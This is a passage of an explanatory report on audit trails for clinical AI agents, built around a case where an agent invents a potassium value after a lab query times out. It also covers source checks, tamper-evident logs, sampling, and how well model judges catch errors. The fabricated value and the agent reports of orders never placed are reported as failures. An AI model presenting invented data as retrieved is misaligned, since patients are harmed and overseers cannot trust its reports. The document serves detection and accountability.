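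| 09:16:10 | Doctor | Create | Digoxin order, patient 1234 |

Nothing in the log looks wrong. The agent queried the laboratory results less than a minute before it drafted the note, and the doctor viewed the draft before signing it. A lawyer for the agent's maker could argue that the software retrieved the right result and the doctor mistyped it, and no entry in the log would contradict that.

A full trail of the same events would hold much more.

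| Time | Event | Recorded detail |
|---|---|---|
| 07:40:00 | Laboratory files a result | Potassium 2.9 mmol/L, final, record k-551, version 1 |
| 09:02:11 | Agent sends tool call 6 | `GET Observation?patient=1234&code=2823-3&_sort=-date&_count=1` |
| 09:02:41 | Software stops waiting | Timeout after 30 seconds, with no Bundle and no count |
| 09:02:42 | Software informs the model | "Request timed out" |
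| 09:02:55 | Model generates the draft | "K 4.1 mmol/L, today", with model, prompt and template versions |
| 09:02:56 | Program checks the sources | Potassium: no matching record in the session, class "absent" |
| 09:02:58 | Agent saves the draft | Full text, confirmed by reading it back |
| 09:14:20 | Doctor opens the draft | Text as displayed, with no mark beside the potassium value |
| 09:15:02 | Doctor signs the note | No edits, laboratory results not opened |
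| 09:16:10 | Doctor signs the order | Digoxin, with the dose and the saved order's number |

The model invented the 4.1 between 09:02:42 and 09:02:55, after receiving an error message that contained no number. The 4.1 was in the draft before the doctor opened it, so it was not the doctor's typing error.

A failed query does not by itself prove that the agent made up the value. The agent might have found a potassium of 4.1 in an old letter during an earlier tool call, or the doctor might have mentioned it in the request. The investigator therefore needs everything the model received in that session. Numbering the tool calls helps because a trail that jumps from call 5 to call 7 is visibly incomplete.

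The EHR vendor's log provides an independent check. If the server received the query at 09:02:11 and sent its answer at 09:02:50, it had the result but sent it nine seconds after the agent's software stopped waiting. The agent's maker might then need to allow more time, and the vendor might need a faster server. This conclusion holds only if the clocks behind the two logs agree.

The trail also shows two failures after the value was invented. The doctor did not open the laboratory result. More than ten minutes before the doctor signed, the software detected that the value had no source, but it still displayed the value without flagging it.

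### How a value without a source should look

The screen should also mark any value that has no source, so that it never looks like a retrieved one. The mark could prevent an injury that a record of the missing source would only help investigate afterward. No US audit log rule requires such a mark, although FDA recommends that decision support software disclose missing inputs.

The simplest way to follow the rule is to have ordinary code, not the model, insert values from the record. For example, the model writes a placeholder for today's potassium, and the code fills it with the number, unit and time from the linked record. If there is no such record, the code writes "potassium not retrieved: search timed out at 09:02". The software runs the source check on any other number in the model's text. If the check finds no source, the software marks the number "no source found" or blocks the draft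 until somebody resolves it.

A warning that a value has no source has to be part of the text. Colours and icons often disappear when a doctor copies a paragraph into another note or the hospital sends a letter to another clinic, so the next reader would see "K 4.1 mmol/L, today" with no sign of doubt. Words such as "no source found" are copied with the value, and clinicians who can't distinguish the colours can still read them.

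If the check wrongly flags half of the real results because one system writes "K" and another writes "potassium", doctors will learn to ignore its warnings. The maker should measure how often the check flags genuine values as well as how often it misses invented ones.

The check also can't catch an invented statement that doesn't include a value, such as "worsening control" in the simulated primary care summary. The software can link such a statement to the passage it relies on, but a person has to judge whether the passage supports it.

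### Making changes to the log visible

In a lawsuit, the hospital or the maker may have a reason to alter the trail, and each will want proof that the other did not. A common technique is to chain the entries together with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if even one character of the text changes. The software calculates each code from the new entry and the previous code:

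code₂ = H(code₁ + entry₂)

code₃ = H(code₂ + entry₃)

If somebody later changes entry 2 from "timeout" to "4.1 mmol/L", code 2 and every later code will no longer match the entries.

A party that controls the whole log could still change an entry and recalculate all the codes. To guard against this, the maker can send the latest code to the hospital every hour, or both can deposit it with an outside service. If the maker later changed an earlier entry, its chain would no longer lead to the saved code, and it would have to explain why.

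The chain shows only that nobody changed an entry after the software wrote it. If the software logged a failed search as successful, the false entry would still pass every check of the chain. Comparing the agent's trail with the EHR's log can reveal such an error.

Certified EHRs must protect their logs and detect alterations, but that requirement does not extend to an uncertified agent's log. A hospital that wants the same protection for the agent's log has to put it in the contract.

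### How long to keep the trail

A hospital should keep the trail for at least as long as somebody can sue over the entry. The periods vary widely.

| Rule or claim | Period |
|---|---|
| Medicare rule on hospital records | At least 5 years |
| HIPAA rule on security documentation | 6 years |
| Malpractice claim in Texas | Generally 2 years, with an outer limit of 10 |
| False Claims Act | 6 years, or up to 10 if the government learns of the facts late |
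| Injury claim in England | 3 years from the injury or from learning of it; for a child, usually until age 21 |
| Claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive | 3 years from learning of the damage, defect and maker, with an outer limit of 10, or 25 for injuries that appear slowly |

The two US record-keeping rules do not clearly cover an agent's audit trail. The Medicare rule covers the medical record, and a hospital could argue that a tool-call log is not part of it. HIPAA's six-year retention requirement applies to policies and to actions that the Security Rule requires a hospital to document. Lawyers differ on whether that includes every line of an access log, so a cautious hospital would assume it does.

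Many limitation periods start only when the patient discovers the injury or its cause, and filled gaps are hard to discover. In the potassium case, the patient or family might at first accept that digoxin had caused a rare reaction, and learn of the potassium level of 2.9 only when another doctor reviewed the chart two years later. By then, a maker that deletes its logs after 30 days, or after the six-month minimum that the EU's AI Act will require, would have destroyed the best evidence.

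Ten years is a reasonable default for adults because it covers most of the outer limits in the table. For children, the hospital should add the years until they reach adulthood. The period should start at the last use of the value rather than at the search, since a later doctor may rely on the same note. Once a claim looks likely, the hospital must stop routine deletion of the relevant entries, however old they are.

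### Volume, privacy, trade secrets and lawsuits

Hospital IT departments may object that a full trail would be too large to keep. If a hospital's agents complete 5,000 tasks a day, each with 27 tool calls (the average in PhysicianBench), and each call adds 20 kilobytes, the trail would grow by 2.7 gigabytes a day.

- **Per day:** 5,000 × 27 × 20 kilobytes = 2.7 gigabytes
- **Per year:** about 1 terabyte
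- **After ten years:** about 10 terabytes

Storing ten years of logs would cost about $200 a month, at an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month. Backups, security and search tools would cost more than the storage, and agents that read scans or long documents would need far more space. Even so, volume is a weak reason to discard records of timeouts and empty Bundles, which matter most here and take up almost no space.

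Privacy is a more serious concern because a full trail copies parts of the chart elsewhere, including records that the agent opened but did not use. The trail might contain a potassium search and a psychiatric note from the same session, and anyone who stole it would have both. HIPAA's security rules also apply to the trail. If the agent's maker hosts it, the maker needs a contract with the hospital that covers patient data.

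Hospitals can copy less patient data into the audit trail if the EHR keeps every version of a record. The trail then needs only a link to the version the agent read and a hash of the EHR's response. It should hold the full response when the search failed, when the software shortened the result, or when the EHR does not keep old versions. Few people need access to the trail, and the hospital should log each time one of them opens it. These measures do not remove the privacy risk, so a hospital might reasonably keep less detail for an agent that only schedules appointments than for one that drafts prescriptions.

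An investigator rarely needs all of a maker's prompts and software, which the maker may resist disclosing as trade secrets. In the potassium case, the important facts are the query, the timeout, the message that reached the model and the template's rule for missing values. The routine audit trail can identify the prompt by a version number and a hash, while the maker keeps the full text. If a dispute arises, a court can order the maker to disclose the text to the experts on both sides and forbid them to share it. The experts can then use the hash to confirm that the maker produced the right version.

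The query and the response contain the hospital's own patient data, so the agent's maker has little basis for keeping them secret from the hospital.

Hospitals and doctors may also fear that a detailed trail will help patients sue them, and sometimes it will. In the potassium case, the trail shows much more clearly than the access log that the doctor signed without opening the laboratory result. A doctor could fairly object to software that records every click for possible use against them in a lawsuit.

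But the same trail shows that the doctor did not type the false number and that the screen gave no warning. If a doctor did open the result, the trail may be the only proof. The trail would also help the hospital recover the maker's share of the damages. In the earlier example of a $4 million verdict, losing the logs raised the hospital's cost from $2 million to $3.2 million.

The fear that an audit trail will be used against a hospital is most justified when the hospital collects the data and never reviews it. If the trail classifies 300 potassium values as "absent", meaning they have no source, over six months and nobody acts on them, a patient's lawyer can argue that the hospital had notice of the defect. Collecting less data would not solve this, because hospitals can already learn from published tests that agents can fail when a lookup fails. Before switching the trail on, a hospital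 should name someone to review values without a source and give that person the authority to switch the agent off.

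## Finding a filled gap and responding to it

An audit trail helps only if somebody uses it. Before launch, a hospital can remove values from test charts and read what the agent writes in their place. After launch, it can compare the values in real notes with the logged search results and check a sample of notes by hand. When staff find a filled gap, they have to protect the patient first, then trace and correct the value, tell the patient, preserve the logs and report the error.

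### Removing values before launch

Qiao and colleagues' EHR-RobustGym contains 5,486 pairs of questions about hospital records. In each pair, the database holds the answer to one question but lacks something needed to answer the other, such as a whole record, a value within a record, or a dose given after a certain test result. An agent passes the unanswerable question only if it both retrieves evidence of what is missing and returns no answer.

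On average, seven large models succeeded on 62.2% of the answerable questions and 37.9% of the unanswerable ones. A hospital that tested only with complete charts would have rated Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about equal, because they scored 82.4% and 83.4% on answerable questions. On unanswerable ones, they scored 37.1% and 58.4%.

Telling models to check the evidence changed their scores on unanswerable questions by −0.5 to +6.1 percentage points. Reinforcement learning on such tasks had a much larger effect, raising the score of Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, from 5.9% to 62.6%. A model's maker can therefore do more about this failure than a hospital can by rewriting a prompt. Most of the models also succeeded in all four attempts on fewer than half of their tasks, which is a reason to run each test several times.

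A simulated outage can give false reassurance if it hits the wrong request. Zhan and colleagues found that because MedGuard sends some requests of its own before the agent's, a brief outage could end before the agent's lookup began. When the outage hit the lookup itself, GPT-OSS-20B did 2.75 percentage points worse with MedGuard than without it. Testers therefore need to confirm in the log that they broke the intended lookup.

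Testers also need to read each test case to check that the deleted information is actually missing. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) automatically deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations, then reviewed 33 of the shortened messages and found that 14 were still answerable. A tester who deletes a potassium result from the laboratory table may leave the same number in a nurse's note, and an agent that finds it there has done nothing wrong.

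### Matching each value to a logged response

Once the agent is in use, a program can compare every value in its notes with the logged responses. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes such a system, which splits a summary into small statements, each with a subject, attribute, value and time, and labels each one "Supported" or "Not Supported" by the patient's record. A clinician then reviews the labels.

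Free text is harder to match. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests a design in which the model must quote its source for each claim. A program checks that the quotation appears word for word in the source, and a model judge then decides whether it supports the claim. The first check catches invented quotations without anyone judging their meaning. The experiment used clinical guidelines, but the method would also suit notes and letters in a chart. A genuine quotation from an old letter would still pass the first check, so the program should also compare dates.

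### How many values to check by hand

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of an agent's lookups return nothing and that the agent fills 2% of those gaps. If each lookup supplies one value, then one value in 1,000 is false (0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001).

If a reviewer checks *n* values and each has probability *p* of being false, the chance of finding at least one false value is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

- **150 values from all lookups:** 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰ = 14%
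- **150 values from empty lookups only:** 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 95%

The reviewer does the same amount of work in both cases. The second sample requires an audit trail that records which lookups returned no data.

A reviewer who finds no false values in a random sample can only put an upper limit on how often they occur. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, the reviewer must check about 3 ÷ *p* values and find none false. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 values, or 12.5 hours at 15 seconds each. Checking only lookups that returned no data is faster. If the agent filled none of the gaps in a random sample of 150 such lookups, the reviewer could be 95% confident that it fills fewer than 2% of them. If 5% of all lookups return no data, the overall rate of false values from this cause is then below one in 1,000, and the check takes less than 40 minutes.

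The smaller sample would miss a tool's fallback values and any results that the agent retrieved but misreported, because the log would record those lookups as successful. A hospital should therefore add some values from successful lookups. It should also spread the sample over many days, since reviewers would learn less from 50 timeouts in one outage than from 50 in different weeks. If reviewers overlook one false value in five, the 95% chance falls to 91%.

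Sampling estimates a rate but does not protect the patients whose notes nobody checked. For a few dangerous decisions, such as starting digoxin, the hospital can have somebody check every empty lookup before the order goes through.

### How well a second model checks the first

A second language model can read every note, but it may miss invented values. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, started with 193 correct runs of clinical tasks and made 416 copies, each with one deliberate error. Six open-weight models judged the correct and faulty versions separately. Ghafouri also ran a rule-based checker, an ordinary program that tests, for example, whether the patient is right and the value is supported. The table shows the share of errors each method caught when the judges saw the full run.

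| Deliberate error | Average judge | Majority of six judges | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Order reported but never placed | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| False clinical value | 49% | 35% | 70% |
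| All 416 errors, including types not shown | 84% | 87% | 71% |

False values were the hardest to catch, even though each one contradicted a response from the EHR. The judges acknowledged the contradiction in their explanations for nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts that were reviewed.

Judges needed the EHR's actual responses to tell correct runs from faulty ones. Judges given only the agent's final answer could not do this, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Adding the agent's reasoning to the full record made judges 18 percentage points worse at catching false values. A hospital that uses a judge should give it the EHR's logged responses but not the agent's reasoning.

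The checker and a majority of the judges together caught 97% of the errors. For every type except false values, one of the two methods caught every case. The 3% they missed, about 12 errors, must therefore all have been false values, or about one false value in five. The study did not test values invented after an empty search, which may be easier to catch because the log contains no number.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained an error, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be real, and the proportion would be even lower for rarer errors. A judge with roughly the best judge's rates across all types of error would catch 85% of false values and wrongly flag 3% of correct ones. Among 10,000 values, ten of them false, it would give eight or nine real warnings and about 300 false ones. If it checked only the 500 empty lookups, with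 all ten false values among them, it would give the same real warnings and about 15 false ones.

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout, a chart search tool that links each claim to its source, at Duke Health. Staff finished their tasks 37.6% faster with Scout, and the quality of their work was no worse. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to compare the claims in 70 outputs with the charts, then checked five of those outputs by hand.

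| GPT-4.1's verdict | Claims | What the hand check found |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 170 | All correct |
| Unsupported | 17 | 11 supported by the chart, 2 correct but poorly cited, 4 wrong |

Most of the warnings were therefore false. In some cases GPT-4.1 had missed evidence that Scout had cited correctly. The wrong claims came from outdated or misclassified information, and none was entirely made up.

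The 170 correct claims are encouraging, but by the same 3 ÷ *n* rule, they are consistent with a miss rate of up to 1.8% among the claims the judge passed, far more than one in 1,000. They also came from only five patients. Duke now combines clinicians' review of each new use, a growing set of cases with known answers, and a model judge that runs periodically and when needed. User feedback could not replace these checks, because users rated only 4.2% of Scout's answers in the pilot.

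GPT-4.1 was too strict with Scout, but judges can also be too lenient. Afrasyab had four models and two independent clinicians judge whether 50 replies handled missing information appropriately. The models approved 66% to 84% of the replies, while the stricter clinician approved 52%. Model judges also tended to favour models from their own company. A hospital should therefore choose a judge from a different company than the agent's and compare the judge's verdicts with those of the hospital's own clinicians.

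### Protecting the patient and tracing the value

In the potassium case, suppose that an hour after the first dose of digoxin, a pharmacist notices the laboratory's result of 2.9. The pharmacist should call the treating doctor before filing any report. The doctor would probably hold the next dose, repeat the potassium test, check the heart rhythm and treat the low potassium. If the patient has already gone home, somebody has to phone them.

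The hospital also needs to stop the agent from filling gaps in other patients' records. It can switch off the function that drafts notes, or limit it to values with a source link. The problem that slowed the laboratory server that morning probably delayed other searches too, so staff should check the audit trail for every note that gives a number after a failed lookup.

Then they can trace where the 4.1 went. It may have reached:

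- later notes, discharge letters and the patient's online record
- alerts and risk scores that used it as an input
- the pharmacy, the family doctor or another hospital
- bills, registries and research data
- summaries by other AI tools

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how errors spread to AI summaries. They had one model add an unsupported possible diagnosis to real hospital records, and a second model then summarised the hospital stay. The added diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of summaries when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. Standard quality scores did not reveal the problem. In a sample that a clinician reviewed, seven of 14 clearly unsupported diagnoses had spread to the summaries, and five of those seven were likely to change the patient's care or prompt unnecessary tests.

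The experiment used tentative diagnoses, and a definite number might spread more or less often. Either way, correcting the original note does not correct a summary that another tool has already written from it. Staff can use source links to find where the value was copied, as long as each later tool also recorded what it read.

### Correcting the chart without erasing the error

Staff should leave the original sentence readable and add a dated, signed correction. Medicare's manual for claim reviewers expects a correction to identify its author and date and to leave the original content in place. For the potassium note, it might read:

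"Correction, 1 December 2026, 11:30. This note gave today's potassium as 4.1 mmol/L. The AI agent's search had timed out, and no laboratory result supports that value. The laboratory reported 2.9 mmol/L at 07:40."

Deleting the filled-in 4.1 would hide why the doctor prescribed digoxin, and it could look like a cover-up. If the agent filed the value as a FHIR Observation, staff can change its status to "entered-in-error", which keeps the record but marks it as one that other software should not rely on.

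A hospital can correct its own mistakes at any time. If the patient asks for a correction, HIPAA's amendment rule, 45 CFR 164.526, gives the hospital 60 days to act, with one extension of up to 30 days. If the hospital agrees, it must:

1. identify the affected records and attach or link the amendment
2. tell the patient
3. make reasonable efforts to inform people the patient names, and others who it knows hold the information and may rely on it to the patient's harm

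The hospital may refuse to amend the record if it is accurate and complete. The sentence in the note reports a false test result, so it is inaccurate, even though the hospital might argue that the note accurately shows what the doctor believed. A patient whose request is refused can add a statement of disagreement to the record.

Another hospital that received the note can generally refuse a patient's request to amend it because it did not create the entry. But once the hospital that created the entry notifies it of an amendment, it must amend its own copy. In the EU and the UK, data protection law gives patients a right to have inaccurate data corrected, normally within a month, and the hospital must generally tell those who received the data about the correction.

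### Telling the patient

A doctor should tell the patient what the note said, what the true result was, what harm the error may have caused and what the hospital is doing about it. The doctor should also say that an AI agent filled the gap, because calling it "a documentation error" would hide the cause.

No general federal law requires US hospitals to tell patients about medical errors, but some states do. Pennsylvania requires written disclosure within seven days of a serious event. Many states keep apologies out of evidence, although some protect only expressions of sympathy, not admissions of fault.

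When an incident causes harm above a certain level, England's statutory duty of candour requires the provider to tell the patient as soon as reasonably practicable, apologise and follow up in writing. If a pharmacist catches a filled gap before the first dose, the incident would usually fall below that level. Telling the patient is still sensible, since the false value may appear in an online record.

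### Freezing the logs

The hospital should start preserving evidence on the day it discovers the filled gap, and a member of the records staff can do this while clinicians treat the patient. The hospital should suspend deletion of the agent's trail, the EHR log and the laboratory system's log, and send written preservation notices to the agent maker and the EHR vendor. If it waits until an internal review ends, the notices may arrive too late.

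The hospital should also ask the maker to keep the exact model, prompt and template available. If staff rerun the request to see whether the error recurs, they should use a test copy so that new entries do not mix with the evidence.

### Who has to report the error

The main reporting duties apply only if the agent is a medical device.

| Rule | Who reports what | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US, 21 CFR Part 803 | Maker tells FDA of a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it recurred | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm |
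| US, 21 CFR Part 803 | Hospital tells FDA and the maker of a death, and the maker of a serious injury | 10 work days |
| EU, MDR Article 87 | Maker tells the national authority of a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| Great Britain, device rules since June 2025 | Maker tells the MHRA of a serious incident | The same as in the EU |

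If the pharmacist had caught the error before the first dose, the maker of a regulated agent would probably have to report it, because a repeat could kill someone. The hospital would not have to, because Part 803 does not require hospitals to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

Several parties have no duty under these rules:

- **Makers of non-device software**, such as most chart search tools, even after a death
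- **Doctors' offices in the US**, because Part 803 does not count them among the facilities that must report
- **Individual clinicians in Great Britain**, who can use the Yellow Card scheme but have no legal duty to do so
- **Hospitals in some EU countries**, since the MDR leaves their duties to national law, although Germany requires professional users to report suspected serious incidents

The EU's AI Act has its own incident rule, but for medical devices it adds only reports about breaches of fundamental rights.

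Other reporting rules depend on the harm, whatever caused it. Many US states require hospitals to report certain serious events. Several base their lists on one from the National Quality Forum, whose 2011 version includes death or serious injury from a failure to follow up or communicate a test result. That category fits the potassium case well, and it applies whether or not the agent is a device. In England, NHS trusts must notify the care regulator of deaths and serious incidents, which they normally do through the national incident service.

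US hospitals can also report voluntarily to ECRI. Federal law generally keeps reports to a registered patient safety organisation out of lawsuits, but it does not protect the chart or the logs.

### Obtaining the logs in a lawsuit

US courts have ordered the disclosure of EHR audit trails in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. In *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* (2016), a New York court ordered a hospital to produce the audit trail, which could help show whether a supervising doctor had reviewed the patient's records. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeals court ordered disclosure of the audit trail for the period after a patient's surgery.

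The argument for disclosing an agent's audit trail is at least as strong, because the chart alone cannot show where the 4.1 came from. The hospital could object that the request is too broad, so the patient's lawyer should limit it to the session that produced the note, the doctor's actions in the record that day, and any earlier reports of invented values. The lawyer can subpoena the agent's maker if it is not a party to the case.

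Doctors may not know that these records exist. In Medical Economics' *The hidden malpractice dangers hidden in AI scribe files* (2026), Sarah Matt warns that what an AI tool records and where it stores the recording can put physicians at risk if they do not ask about it.

### When the logs are gone

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. The duty generally begins when the party should expect a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone files one. In federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence. A judge works through it in steps:

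1. Should the party have preserved the log because it expected a lawsuit?
2. Did it lose the log because it failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Can other evidence restore or replace the log?
4. If not, did the loss harm the other side's case? The judge can then order measures no greater than necessary to repair that harm.
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the evidence? Only then can the judge tell the jury to presume that the log was unfavourable, or decide the case against the party.

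If the agent maker deleted its log after 30 days under its normal schedule, before anyone knew about the error, it probably had no duty to keep the log for a lawsuit. If it deleted the log a week after the hospital's notice because nobody read the notice, the judge could let the patient tell the jury about the loss. The most severe penalties would require proof that the maker deleted the log to get rid of evidence.

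The EHR vendor's log might replace part of the log data that the agent's maker lost. It could show that the server answered too late, but not what message the model received. A hospital can also be responsible for a log that the maker stores, because many courts treat a contractual right to obtain data as control over it. Most malpractice cases are in state courts, and some states allow harsh penalties for losing evidence through carelessness alone.

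### Whether a court will admit the logs

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. Courts usually exclude it, but the business records exception in Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) covers most medical charts. To qualify, a record must have been made as a regular practice, at about the time of the event, by someone with knowledge or from information that person supplied. The opponent can still object that the record is untrustworthy.

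| Evidence | What a party offers it to prove | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call log | The search timed out | Usually not hearsay, because no person made the statement |
| Laboratory record | The potassium was 2.9 | Business record |
| Signed note, offered by the patient | The doctor relied on 4.1 | Not hearsay, because the patient says the number is false |
| Signed note, offered by the hospital | The potassium was 4.1 | Weak business record, because nobody with knowledge supplied the number |

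The party that offers the log must also authenticate it by showing that it is what the party says it is. Rule 901(b)(9) allows this through evidence that the system produces accurate results, and Rule 902(13) allows a qualified person to certify the log in writing. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines how federal courts used Rule 901(b)(9) between 2020 and April 2026, in response to a suggestion that the rule confuses authenticity with reliability. A memo to the rules committee had warned that abolishing the rule could cause problems for simple machine records, which would include a log of timeouts.

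### Proposed Rule 707

A federal committee has spent three years considering how courts should treat AI-generated evidence. Under its proposed Rule 707, a party that offers AI output that amounts to expert opinion, without an expert witness, would have to meet the reliability standards that apply to experts. The law firm Proskauer notes that the committee's example was a malpractice case in which an AI report concluded that a physician had missed a diagnosis.

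The rule would probably not apply to a log entry recording a timeout, because it contains no opinion. It could apply if a party offered a model judge's verdict that the agent's note was unsupported. In the Scout hand check, 11 of 17 such verdicts were wrong, so a court would have good reason to ask how reliable the model judge was.

In May 2025, the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department opposed. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the committee decided a year later not to proceed with that version. Its revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system produced its output, but would accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note suggests that courts consider "what records the system keeps, what is deleted", and whether others can reproduce or audit the output.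 An agent maker with a complete trail would find it easier to meet that test than one with only an access log.

Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* said the committee planned an October symposium on whether it needed the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

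Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no existing rule squarely stops a non-expert from testifying about what ChatGPT concluded. Bellin would use hearsay law to fill this gap. The committee had doubted that approach because the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. For now, a party that wants to rely on a model judge's verdict would be wise to call an expert who can explain the model's error rate and compare its verdict with the log.
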